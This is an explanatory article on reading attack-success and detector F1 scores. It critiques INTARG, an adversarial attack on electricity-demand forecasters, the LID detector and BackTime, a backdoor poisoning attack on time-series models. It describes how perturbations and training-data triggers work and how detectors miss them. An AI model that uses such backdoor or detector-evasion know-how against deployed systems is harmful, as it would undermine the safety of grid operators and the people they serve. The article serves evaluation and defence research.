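# Attack success and detector F1 scores: why they can conflict and how to report both

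## What attack success and F1 each measure

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to the data the system reads, made to cause a wrong output. Researchers who study such attacks usually want to know how much harm the attack does and whether anyone would notice it. They report the harm as a forecast error or an attack success rate. To test whether the attack would be noticed, they run a second program, a detector, on a mixture of altered and unaltered inputs. They report how well it tells them apart, most often as an F1 score, a single figure between 0 and 1.

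Attack success and detector F1 often appear side by side in one table, which can be hard to interpret without knowing what each one measures. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a program that forecasts household electricity use. In one comparison, the forecast error was 0.253 under the paper's new attack and 0.117 under a baseline attack, while the detector's F1 was 0.165 and 0.369 respectively. Forecast error was more than twice as high under the new attack, and the lower F1 may mean that the attack was also harder to detect. But F1 also falls if the detector raises more false alarms on unaltered data or if the test contains fewer attacks, and these results don't show which explains the lower score.

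### Forecasters, classifiers and detectors

A forecaster uses recent measurements to predict the next one, such as the power a house will draw in the coming minute. A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker who can alter either model's input adds an adversarial perturbation to it. This change is computed to make the output as wrong as possible, and is usually small enough that a person would see nothing odd.

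A detector is a separate component that labels each input as attacked or clean. It typically scores how suspicious the input looks and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Whoever runs the detector can change this threshold. Lowering it can increase both the number of attacks caught and the number of false alarms, and can't decrease either. Recall, precision and F1 therefore describe a detector at one threshold, called its operating point, and can change when the threshold does.

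### Measuring the damage

For a forecaster the usual measure is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Here yᵢ is the actual value, ŷᵢ is the forecast, and n is the number of forecasts. Squaring makes a few large misses weigh more than many small ones. The sum can include every forecast or only those the attacker interfered with. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues include only the attacked time steps, so that untouched ones do not dilute the result.

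RMSE measures how far a forecast is from the truth, and a forecaster makes some error even without an attacker. The damage is the error the attack adds, so a reader also needs the clean error, which is the error on the same inputs without the perturbation. Suppose an attack brings the RMSE on some set of hours to 0.25. If those hours were hard to forecast and the clean error was already 0.20, the attacker has achieved rather little, but a clean error of 0.05 would mean the attack did a great deal of damage.

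For a classifier the usual measure is the attack success rate:

ASR = (attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal) / (all attacked inputs)

The attack's goal needs to be stated because success can be defined in more than one way. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who wants one particular wrong class succeeds only when the classifier outputs that class. The system's designer does not know which class the attacker wanted and may count any changed prediction as a success. The same set of attacks can therefore have two success rates, with the designer's at least as high as the attacker's. With either goal, ASR in this sense ignores the detector, so an input that changes the classifier's answer counts as a success even if the detector flags it.

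### Measuring detection

A detector's test set holds attacked inputs and clean ones, and every input ends up in one of four counts. True positives (TP) are attacked inputs that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacked inputs that it lets through. False positives (FP) are clean inputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are clean inputs that it lets through. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

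- Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and one minus recall is the bypass rate. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacked. The two are easy to confuse. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection in industry, gives the right formula for precision but describes it as the fraction of detected attacks among all attacks in the dataset, which is recall.

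F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the smaller of the two, so excellent recall cannot make up for very poor precision. Within limits, though, a detector can trade one for the other and keep the same F1. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 objects, 300 of them in the class of interest. One classifier has precision 0.942 and recall 0.650, another has precision 0.654 and recall 0.933, and both have an F1 of 0.769. If the 300 objects were attacks, the first detector would miss 105 of them and raise 12 false alarms, while the second would miss 20 and raise 148. Most operators would strongly prefer one of these detectors to the other, but F1 does not distinguish them. Christen and colleagues conclude that nobody should report F1 without also reporting precision and recall.

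The later cases require two more measures. The first is AUC, the area under the curve of recall against FPR as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its laxest. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, gives an intuitive interpretation that he credits to Stephen Robertson. Applied to attacks, AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups completely has an AUC of 1.

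Researchers can compute AUC without choosing a threshold, and critics object to it for that reason. Christen and colleagues say that researchers should never use it to compare classifiers, because it amounts to an average over thresholds that is weighted differently for each classifier. Even if that view is too strict, much of the area lies at false positive rates that no operator would tolerate.

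The second measure, TPR at a fixed FPR, addresses that difficulty directly. Evaluators set the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of clean data, such as 1%, and report the recall at that threshold. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) reports results close to this form for a detector built to protect energy-forecasting models. At a threshold of 0.860, the false rejection rate was 1.0% offline and 1.9% online, and the false acceptance rate was 3.9%. If those terms have their usual meanings, the detector missed 3.9% of attacked inputs and flagged 1.9% of clean inputs online. The false positive rate was nearly twice as high online as offline, which an F1 score would not show.

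### Four outcomes for an attacked input

ASR sorts attacked inputs by whether they did harm. Recall sorts the same inputs by whether the detector flagged them. Putting the two together gives four possible outcomes, here with a letter for the number of inputs in each:

| | Detector flags the input | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack reaches its goal (harmful)** | a | b |
| **Attack misses its goal (harmless)** | c | d |

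ASR adds up the top row: (a + b) / (a + b + c + d). Recall adds up the left-hand column: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d). What an operator has most reason to fear is b, the attacks that do their harm and raise no alarm, and neither measure isolates it. (The share of attacked inputs in that cell is the joint success rate.)

Nor can a reader work b out from the two measures. Take 100 attacked inputs, with an ASR of 60% and a recall of 60%. It may be that the detector flags exactly the 60 harmful inputs, in which case b is zero and the detector has stopped everything that mattered. It may also be that it flags all 40 harmless inputs and only 20 of the harmful ones, and then 40 attacks get through and do damage. Both cases would produce the same two entries in a results table. (With a forecaster there is a further step, since error is a matter of degree. Someone must first decide how much added error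 counts as harmful before there are any cells to fill.)

F1 uses the table in yet another way. In these letters, TP is a + c and FN is b + d, so that

F1 = 2(a + c) / [2(a + c) + FP + (b + d)]

F1 does not measure harm, so missing an attacked input that changed nothing lowers it as much as missing a disastrous one. F1 also depends on FP, the number of clean inputs the detector flags. Suppose that the detector above, which flags 60 of 100 attacked inputs, also flags 5 of 100 clean ones. Its F1 is 120/165, or 0.73. If the clean data become more erratic and the detector flags 50 of the 100 clean inputs, F1 drops to 120/210, or 0.57, although every attacked input has the same outcome as before. The attack slips past the detector no more often, but it may be harder to pick out from among the alarms, which is a different kind of concealment and depends on the clean data as much as on the attacker.

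### How prevalence moves F1

FP also grows if the test set simply contains more clean inputs. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are attacked. For a detector with recall R and false positive rate f, facing inputs of which a share p are attacked, the counts as fractions of the whole are TP = pR, FN = p(1 − R) and FP = (1 − p)f. Substituting these into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2pR / [p + pR + (1 − p)f]

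The table below shows F1 scores, calculated from the formula, for a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs. Only the mix of attacks and clean inputs varies. The last column gives the F1 score of a detector that flags every input.

| Share of inputs attacked | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
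| 1 in 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

Every row uses the same detector, and only the number of clean inputs per attack changes. As that number rises, F1 falls from a score that looks strong to one that looks like a failure. Recall, FPR and AUC stay the same because recall is calculated from attacked inputs alone, FPR from clean inputs alone, and AUC from pairs of one attacked and one clean input.

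The last column follows from the same formula. A rule that flags everything has a recall of 1 and an FPR of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (p + p + 1 − p), which simplifies to 2p / (1 + p). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that this is the highest expected F1 an uninformative classifier can achieve. If such a classifier flags c inputs from a set with a positives and base rate p, its expected F1 is 2cp / (a + c). This rises with c, so it is highest when the classifier flags every input. A researcher who tunes a useless detector for F1 will therefore end up with one that flags everything, and it will score 0.67 on a balanced test.

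This baseline is the first thing to compute when reading an F1 score. An F1 of 0.60 is below it if half of the inputs are attacked and far above it if one in ten is. An F1 below the baseline shows only that the detector, at that threshold, has a lower F1 than a rule that ignores the input. The scores behind the threshold may still be useful. For example, a detector with a very strict threshold might catch 40% of attacks on a balanced test and never raise a false alarm. Its F1 is 0.57, which is lower than the F1 from flagging everything, even though every alarm it gives is correct.

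Lipton and colleagues also prove that when a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so the best threshold depends on the other inputs in the test. In their example, the classifier flags an input with a 10% chance of being positive if it is the most suspicious in its batch. Among many inputs with a 50% chance each, the threshold is about one third, so the same input passes. If a study tunes its detector for F1 separately for each attack, the operating point may well change from attack to attack.

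Axelsson (1999) made this point about prevalence in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that false alarms limit what an intrusion detector can do more than missed intrusions do. He repeated the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starting from a medical example. In the example, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

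Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The prevalence is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. The probability that an alarm signals a real intrusion, which is precision under another name, follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(intrusion | alarm) = pR / [pR + (1 − p)f]

With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. Cutting recall to 0.7 lowers precision only to about 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to around 2%, even with perfect recall. By the formula above, the F1 of that last detector would be about 0.04, though it catches every intrusion and passes 99.9% of ordinary records.

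The installation is hypothetical, and Axelsson had to guess how many intrusions it would see. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he borrowed from studies of power stations and paper mills. The arithmetic does not depend on these assumptions, and later work supports it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of a detector for malicious commands, reports many more false positives than expected and attributes them to the base rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and that rates of one in a thousand were rare.

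There is less agreement on how to handle false alarms. Axelsson thought that an officer who finds that half the alarms are false will soon ignore them all. The study of malicious commands recommends accepting the false alarms and having analysts sift them, because a stricter threshold risks missing a real attack. The right choice surely depends on how many analysts there are and how much harm a missed attack would do, and F1 measures neither.

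### Where F1 came from and when it is a fair summary

F1 was designed to evaluate programs that extract information from text, not attacks or classifiers. According to Christen and colleagues, Nancy Chinchor proposed it for this purpose in 1992, and it spread from there into machine learning generally. It derives from E, the measure of effectiveness that Van Rijsbergen developed for document search systems, and equals 1 − E when the user cares equally about precision and recall.

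Leaving out true negatives makes sense in document search, where they are the irrelevant documents that the system correctly did not return. There may be any number of them, and adding a million more should not make the system look better. But in attack detection, a true negative is a clean input, such as someone's meter reading or email, that the detector correctly leaves alone, and doing so is half of the detector's job. Powers (2020), in a paper also titled *Evaluation*, lists the neglect of negatives among the biases of precision, recall and F1, along with their dependence on prevalence and their failure to allow for chance.

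F1 therefore depends on which class the researcher calls positive. At a prevalence of one in ten, the same decisions by the detector in the table above give an F1 of 0.77 if attacked inputs are the positive class and 0.97 if clean inputs are. This matters in practice because Malinin and Gales label an input positive when it passes as clean.

*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) finds that F1 is the optimal compromise between ranking by precision and ranking by recall in one idealised case, where the share of true negatives is fixed and all possible performances are equally likely. But it also notes that F1 gives no weight to true negatives, and its full title says that the best score is rarely F1. Christen and colleagues are stricter and would allow F1 only where mistakes on one of the two classes are clearly irrelevant to the problem.

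For attack detection, F1 is a fair short summary when two detectors are tested on the same inputs, attacks are about as common in those inputs as they would be in use, and precision and recall are reported with it. It is much less safe for comparing results across different test sets. Van Rijsbergen warned that a comparison between document collections must allow for the density of relevant documents in each, or else use the false positive rate. Comparing two attacks by F1 has the same problem, because the attacked inputs differ between attacks, and sometimes the clean inputs do too.

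## A power-demand forecasting attack with higher error and lower F1

INTARG, the attack that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues propose, had a higher forecast error and a lower F1 than the baseline attack. But the two attacks alter different inputs, which alone could explain much of both results.

The electricity forecaster is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which picks up short local patterns. Readings arrive every minute, and the system keeps only those from the most recent days. The attacker can see inside the forecaster and alter the readings it receives, but cannot change the forecaster, its training data or the detector.

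INTARG's new feature is how it chooses when to attack. With each forecast, the system produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. INTARG attacks when the current interval is among the widest of recent ones. The width cut-off adjusts to the data so that INTARG attacks roughly a chosen share of time steps, which Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues put at under 10%.

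The attack alters the readings using one of three standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts the readings in one step, in the direction that raises the forecast error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, and NI-FGSM adds momentum to the repeated steps. All three methods cap the change to any reading at ε, on a scale where readings normally run from 0 to 1.

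The baseline is an attack from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024), which does not choose its moments. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues test both attacks on two sets of data. The Household data are about two million readings from a single home, and the Pecan Street data come from 25 houses in Austin, Texas, with results averaged over the houses. These are some of the rows they report, with the ratio of the two errors added:

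| Data and method | ε | RMSE, INTARG | RMSE, baseline | Ratio | F1, INTARG | F1, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, FGSM | 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 2.16 | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| Household, BIM | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.17 | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| Household, BIM | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.08 | 0.209 | 0.556 |
| Household, NI-FGSM | 0.05 | 0.295 | 0.262 | 1.13 | 0.018 | 0.581 |
| Household, NI-FGSM | 0.15 | 0.393 | 0.348 | 1.13 | 0.101 | 0.596 |
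| Pecan Street, FGSM | 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 | 1.60 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| Pecan Street, BIM | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.41 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| Pecan Street, NI-FGSM | 0.05 | 0.242 | 0.104 | 2.33 | 0.231 | 0.244 |

INTARG has higher error and lower F1 than the baseline in all 18 comparisons across the two datasets, but the largest differences in error and F1 mostly occur in different rows. On the Household data at ε = 0.05, F1 drops most with NI-FGSM, from 0.581 to 0.018, while the error is only 1.13 times the baseline's. With BIM at the same ε, the error is 2.17 times the baseline's, but F1 drops only from 0.434 to 0.248. The mismatch is greater on Pecan Street, where the row with the largest error ratio has an F1 just 0.029 below the baseline's. Quoting the largest error ratio and the largest drop in F1 together would therefore combine results from different rows as if they described one attack.

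### What the error ratios compare

According to the abstract, the framework can raise the prediction error by up to 2.42 times while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps. In the body of the paper, 2.42 is the ratio of the framework's error to the baseline attack's error on the Pecan Street data (the rounded errors in the table give 2.41). The equivalent ratio for the Household data is 2.17. Neither ratio measures damage, because neither uses the error without an attack, although a reader of the abstract could easily assume that 2.42 does.

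The Household baseline also appears to come from a different experiment. Its six FGSM and BIM errors match, to three decimals, errors that Krishan and colleagues published in 2024. But Krishan and colleagues used a different kind of forecaster, a long short-term memory network (LSTM). They also averaged the readings by day, which left about 1,400 data points, and attacked every step of their test set. A CNN reading minute-by-minute data would be very unlikely to produce the same six errors, so the figures most likely come from the earlier paper, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the two strategies as running under the same experimental conditions. If the figures do come from the earlier paper, the ratio of 2.17 reflects changes in forecaster and time scale as well as in attack.

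The NI-FGSM rows fit this explanation. Krishan and colleagues did not test that method, so its baseline errors must come from another source. At ε = 0.05, the baseline error on the Household data doubles from 0.129 with BIM to 0.262 with NI-FGSM, while on Pecan Street it rises only from 0.100 to 0.104. In the three Household rows for NI-FGSM, INTARG's error is only 13% to 15% above the baseline's. This objection does not apply to the Pecan Street ratios, since Krishan and colleagues did not use those data.

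Krishan and colleagues reported that their forecaster had an RMSE of about 0.076 before the attack and 0.117 after FGSM at ε = 0.05, an increase of 54%. The INTARG tables don't include a pre-attack error for either attack.

### Clean error on the steps INTARG selects

The missing clean error matters more for INTARG than for most attacks because of how INTARG chooses which time steps to attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say it attacks when the forecaster is most confident, and write that "larger widths indicate higher confidence". Normally, a wider prediction interval indicates lower confidence, because it allows for larger errors in the forecast.

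The intervals come from a method that Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. It first estimates a low and a high quantile of the next value, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. It then uses held-out data to move both ends in or out by the same amount, so that the intervals contain the true value as often as intended. Romano and colleagues state that the length of an interval reflects the uncertainty in the prediction. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues likewise write elsewhere in their paper that intervals can widen in volatile periods and narrow in stable ones.

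So the rule as published picks the steps with the widest prediction intervals, many of which fall at times of peak demand. The clean error on those steps is probably above average, since a wide interval is a sign of a hard forecast. It may not be, because the method guarantees coverage only on average, not at each step, and even that guarantee assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter.

Scoring only the attacked steps is then a problem, because INTARG's error is measured on deliberately chosen steps. In an invented example, a forecaster has a clean RMSE of 0.20 on the tenth of steps with the widest intervals and 0.05 on the rest. Its clean RMSE over all steps is √(0.1 × 0.20² + 0.9 × 0.05²), or 0.079. An attacker who selected the widest tenth and altered nothing would report an error of 0.20, about 2.5 times the error over the whole series.

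The published figures allow a rough check on whether something like this happened. There is no attack at ε = 0, so the error there is the clean error. The last column below estimates it by extending a straight line through the three Pecan Street errors back to ε = 0. These estimates are not in the paper.

| Pecan Street RMSE | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | Estimate at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
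| INTARG, FGSM | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.217 |
| INTARG, BIM | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.218 |
| INTARG, NI-FGSM | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.290 | 0.219 |
| Baseline, FGSM | 0.098 | 0.130 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| Baseline, BIM | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.062 |
| Baseline, NI-FGSM | 0.104 | 0.141 | 0.179 | 0.066 |

The three INTARG lines meet at almost the same point, as they should if all three methods alter the same steps and those steps have a clean error of about 0.22. The baseline lines meet at 0.06 to 0.07. By these estimates, the clean error on INTARG's steps is more than three times that on the baseline's. At ε = 0.05, INTARG would then add 0.01 to 0.02 to the RMSE and the baseline would add 0.03 to 0.04, which reverses the published order.

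That reversal is weak evidence because it rests on only three points. The error could rise steeply below ε = 0.05 and then level off, in which case the true clean error would be lower than estimated. The order also depends on the measure. In mean squared error, INTARG still adds slightly more than the baseline at ε = 0.05, because pushing a forecast further off increases the squared error more when the forecast is already far off. The estimates do suggest that most of the gap between the two attacks could have existed without either attack.

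The selected steps may still be a good choice for an attacker. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues argue that errors at peak demand can do more operational harm, and a grid operator might well agree. RMSE doesn't capture that difference in harm, because it gives every attacked step the same weight regardless of when it occurs.

### What the F1 scores imply about recall

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues interpret the lower F1 as a sign that INTARG is stealthier, explaining that the detector still catches a large fraction of the attacks but also flags many clean inputs. Their explanation implies that recall stayed high and precision fell. The tables don't include recall, precision, or the prevalence of attacks in the detector's test. The attack rate suggests that about 10% of the inputs were attacked, and the calculations here assume that figure.

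At 10% prevalence, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.18. The detector's F1 scores against INTARG with FGSM and BIM range from 0.165 to 0.266 across the two datasets, so it did little better than flagging everything, and in two Household rows it did worse.

The formula for F1 in terms of prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate f also puts limits on recall. For any given recall, F1 is lowest when the detector flags every clean input, that is, when f = 1. The formula then reduces to 2pR / (1 + pR), so F1 can't be less than that. Rearranging this gives a ceiling on recall:

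R ≤ F1 / [p(2 − F1)]

Setting f = 0 instead gives a lower bound, R ≥ F1 / (2 − F1). For NI-FGSM on the Household data at ε = 0.05, F1 is 0.018, so recall is between about 1% and 9% and the detector missed at least nine attacks in ten. At ε = 0.10, F1 is 0.036 and recall is at most 18%. If the prevalence is right, the explanation that the detector still catches most attacks is wrong for these two rows.

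An F1 of 0.165, the score for FGSM at ε = 0.05, is compatible with any recall from 9% to 90%. If recall was 70%, which would fit the paper's account, the detector must have flagged about 75% of clean inputs. It would then have flagged clean inputs more often than attacked ones, which is worse than random guessing, and an operator would switch it off. With NI-FGSM, the detector might instead raise almost no alarms while the attacks went through. Both failures appear as a low F1, but a defender would respond to them differently. A detector that raises too many alarms may only need a stricter threshold, whereas one with a recall under 9% may not detect the attack at all.

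These figures depend on the assumed share of inputs that are attacked. If it were only 5%, the highest recall possible with an F1 of 0.018 would double to 18%. A detector with an F1 of 0.165 and a recall of 70% would have a false positive rate of 36%, which is poor but better than chance.

Prevalence may also differ between the two attacks. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the baseline as attacking every time step in the test set, but also say they kept the attack rates approximately equal. The baseline's F1 scores can be compared with INTARG's if the rates were equal, but not if the detector's test of the baseline had as many attacked inputs as clean ones. A detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 44% has an F1 of 0.25 when a tenth of the inputs are attacked and 0.65 when half are. That difference is larger than most of the F1 differences in the tables, and it would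 arise even if both attacks were equally easy to detect.

The phrase "10% of time steps" is ambiguous because the forecaster's input windows overlap. Each reading appears in many consecutive windows. If each window holds 60 readings and the attacker alters every tenth window, a tenth of the forecasts are under attack, but every reading belongs to at least one altered window.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that most attacks on forecasters treat each window separately and so assign several false values to the same moment. This would be impossible in a real record, which has only one value for each moment. INTARG also appears to work window by window, since it leaves every unselected input clean. On a real meter, the false readings would stay in the record and enter the next windows, which a test would label as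 clean. If a detector correctly flagged those windows, the test would count them as false alarms, lowering the detector's F1.

### How the LID detector works

All of these F1 scores come from one detector, which uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a point, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from it. If the data lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface, it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid volume by eight.

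Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed using this to find attacks in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Normal data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, much as a sheet of paper occupies a small part of a room. An adversarial perturbation can move an input in any direction, so it tends to push the input slightly off the sheet. Its neighbours then lie in more directions than usual, and the LID estimate rises. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from the input to its k nearest neighbours among normal examples:

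LID = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

The estimate is high when most of the neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one, because the logarithms are then close to zero. Ma and colleagues calculate the estimate at every layer of the network under attack, since each layer represents the input differently. They train a simple classifier on attacked, clean and randomly noisy examples to combine the estimates into one score.

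Ma and colleagues tested the LID detector on equal numbers of attacked, clean and noisy images and reported AUC. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, AUC ranged from 0.82 for FGSM to nearly 1.00 for one version of BIM. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues applied the detector to electricity readings and scored it by F1, so the good results on images are weak evidence of how it should have performed there. Ma and colleagues presented LID mainly as a way to study attacks, not as a complete defence.

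Later tests on images were much less favourable. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained the detector on the same attack it would face and varied how confident the attack made the classifier in its wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of low-confidence examples from one well-known attack. When the attack aimed for higher confidence, recall fell to 43%, although AUC was still 0.83. In most of their CIFAR-10 tests, the detector caught fewer than half of the attacks. Training it on a mixture of confidence levels made the results worse, and when Lu and colleagues built the attacks on a different network, it caught between 1% and 23% on CIFAR-10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports another test, in which the detector passed 97% of attacked images as benign, compared with 98% of clean ones.

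Researchers still use LID. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026), for example, applies it to altered speech recordings. But Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) observe in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers have often relied on it without fully explaining why it should detect attacks.

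Given this record, a low F1 from the LID detector is weak evidence that an attack is stealthy. INTARG selects when to attack based on interval width, and selects perturbations based on their effect on the forecast, so any evasion of the detector is a side effect. A different detector might catch the same attacks easily, and an attacker who knew about the LID detector might evade it more often.

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* gives some idea of how much the choice of detector matters. Its detector, built on another principle, makes several forecasts from shortened versions of the same input and flags the input if the forecasts disagree. On hourly consumption data from northern Illinois, it missed at most 1% of inputs altered by FGSM, BIM and a stronger variant of BIM, and flagged 3.9% of clean ones. The attacks more than doubled the mean absolute error, from 0.257 to between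 0.534 and 0.665.

The same study also tried an attack that altered only 40% of the readings in each input. The mean absolute error was 0.403, compared with 0.425 when the attack altered all of them, and the detector missed 1.0% of the inputs instead of 1.9%, so altering fewer readings did not make the attack harder to detect. This doesn't show that the detector would catch INTARG, which was tested with a different forecaster and different data, and which limits the number of inputs it attacks, not the number of readings it alters in each one.

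### What the study establishes and what would settle the rest

The INTARG results do show a consistent pattern. Attacked forecasts at the selected steps were worse than forecasts under the baseline attack, and the LID detector scored lower on INTARG in every comparison. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues conclude that when to attack can matter as much as how. Their results support this in that the choice of steps strongly affects both scores, but they don't show that the choice increases the damage or hides the attack from detectors in general.

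Clean RMSE on the attacked steps, reported for both attacks, would do the most to show how much damage they cause. If it were near 0.22 for INTARG on Pecan Street, most of the reported error would come from the forecaster. A column for the same perturbations at randomly chosen steps, with the same CNN and attack rate, would then isolate the effect of the selection rule and remove the doubt about the Household baseline. Another column, for the steps with the narrowest intervals, would test the strategy the paper describes in words, which is to attack when the forecaster is confident.

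The tables should report recall, the false positive rate and the share of test inputs that were attacked, not F1 alone. A reader can use recall and the false positive rate to calculate F1 for any mix of attacked and clean inputs. For example, the energy-forecasting detector that misses 1% of attacks and flags 3.9% of clean inputs would have an F1 of 0.98 if half the inputs were attacked and 0.85 if a tenth were. Running the LID detector on the selected inputs without the perturbation would also help. If it flagged them about as often as the attacked versions, it would be reacting to unusual demand rather than to the attack.

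## Poisoned forecasting data: F1 of 0.5 and of 0 on the same attack

Unlike INTARG, which changes the readings given to a trained forecaster, a backdoor attack changes part of the training data. The attacker makes a chosen pattern, such as a hump in demand, always follow a short sequence of values called the trigger. The trained model forecasts normally on ordinary data, but when the trigger appears in its input, it forecasts the attacker's pattern.

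Researchers measure the damage by giving the model inputs that contain the trigger and computing the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between its forecast and the attacker's pattern. A lower error therefore means a stronger attack, whereas it usually means a weaker one, as with INTARG.

BackTime, published in 2024, is a backdoor attack on models that forecast several variables at once. On PEMS03, a road-traffic dataset, the poisoned models' forecasts differed from the attacker's target pattern by 17.5 on average, about half the 35.6 for models trained on clean data. Error on clean inputs rose only from 17.3 to 18.2, so an owner who checked the model's accuracy would have noticed little.

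### Two F1 scores and what they could mean

BackTime's designers tested whether two anomaly detectors could find the altered parts of the data. GDN (graph deviation network) learns how sensors move together, predicts each one from the others, and scores how far the actual readings depart from the prediction. USAD (unsupervised anomaly detection) learns to reconstruct normal data and scores how badly the reconstruction fails. Neither looks for triggers as such. Both learned from clean data and then scored the poisoned training series, with these results:

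| Dataset | GDN F1 | GDN AUC | USAD F1 | USAD AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 0.501 | 0.545 | 0.000 | 0.515 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 0.497 | 0.527 | 0.000 | 0.518 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 0.499 | 0.533 | 0.067 | 0.498 |
| Weather | 0.602 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.539 |
| ETTm1 (electricity transformer) | 0.497 | 0.537 | 0.000 | 0.528 |

The designers took F1 scores near 0.5 and near 0 to mean that the detector does little better than guessing. The AUC column mostly supports this interpretation, except for GDN on Weather. However, 0.5 is the chance level for AUC, not for F1.

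An F1 score has to be judged against the prevalence of poisoned steps, which was high here. BackTime poisons 3% of time steps, and at each one it writes a 4-step trigger and a 7-step pattern. If these 11-step stretches do not overlap, they cover 33% of the series. Flagging every step would then give an F1 of 0.496, and flagging each step by coin toss would give about 0.40. On four of the five datasets, GDN's F1 was between 0.497 and 0.501, almost the same as flagging every step.

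So GDN probably flagged nearly every time step. The baseline depends only on the share of altered steps, which is the same by design in every dataset. That would explain why GDN's score was almost the same on traffic and transformer data. If GDN had found real traces of the attack, it would probably have found more in some datasets than in others. USAD's F1 of 0 means that it flagged either nothing or only clean steps.

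These are opposite failures for an operator, although the raw scores behind them may be equally useless. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) argue in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* that the effect of an attack on detectors like these shows mainly in the raw scores, before researchers apply a threshold and compute F1. If the raw scores carry no information, a lax threshold produces an F1 of about 0.50 on BackTime's data and a very strict one produces 0.

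Tariq and colleagues also show that an attacker can cause either failure on purpose. They altered the detector's input slightly to make either anomalies look normal or normal data look anomalous. In one example, small changes to satellite data led the detector to flag the whole sample. Both attacks lower F1, but only the first hides anomalies.

GDN's 0.50 could also be an average of two F1 scores. Some software computes F1 once with attacked steps as the positive class and once with clean steps, then averages the two. If attacks are rare, a detector that flags nothing scores 0 on the first and close to 1 on the second, so its average is nearly 0.5. With 3% of steps attacked, the average is 0.49.

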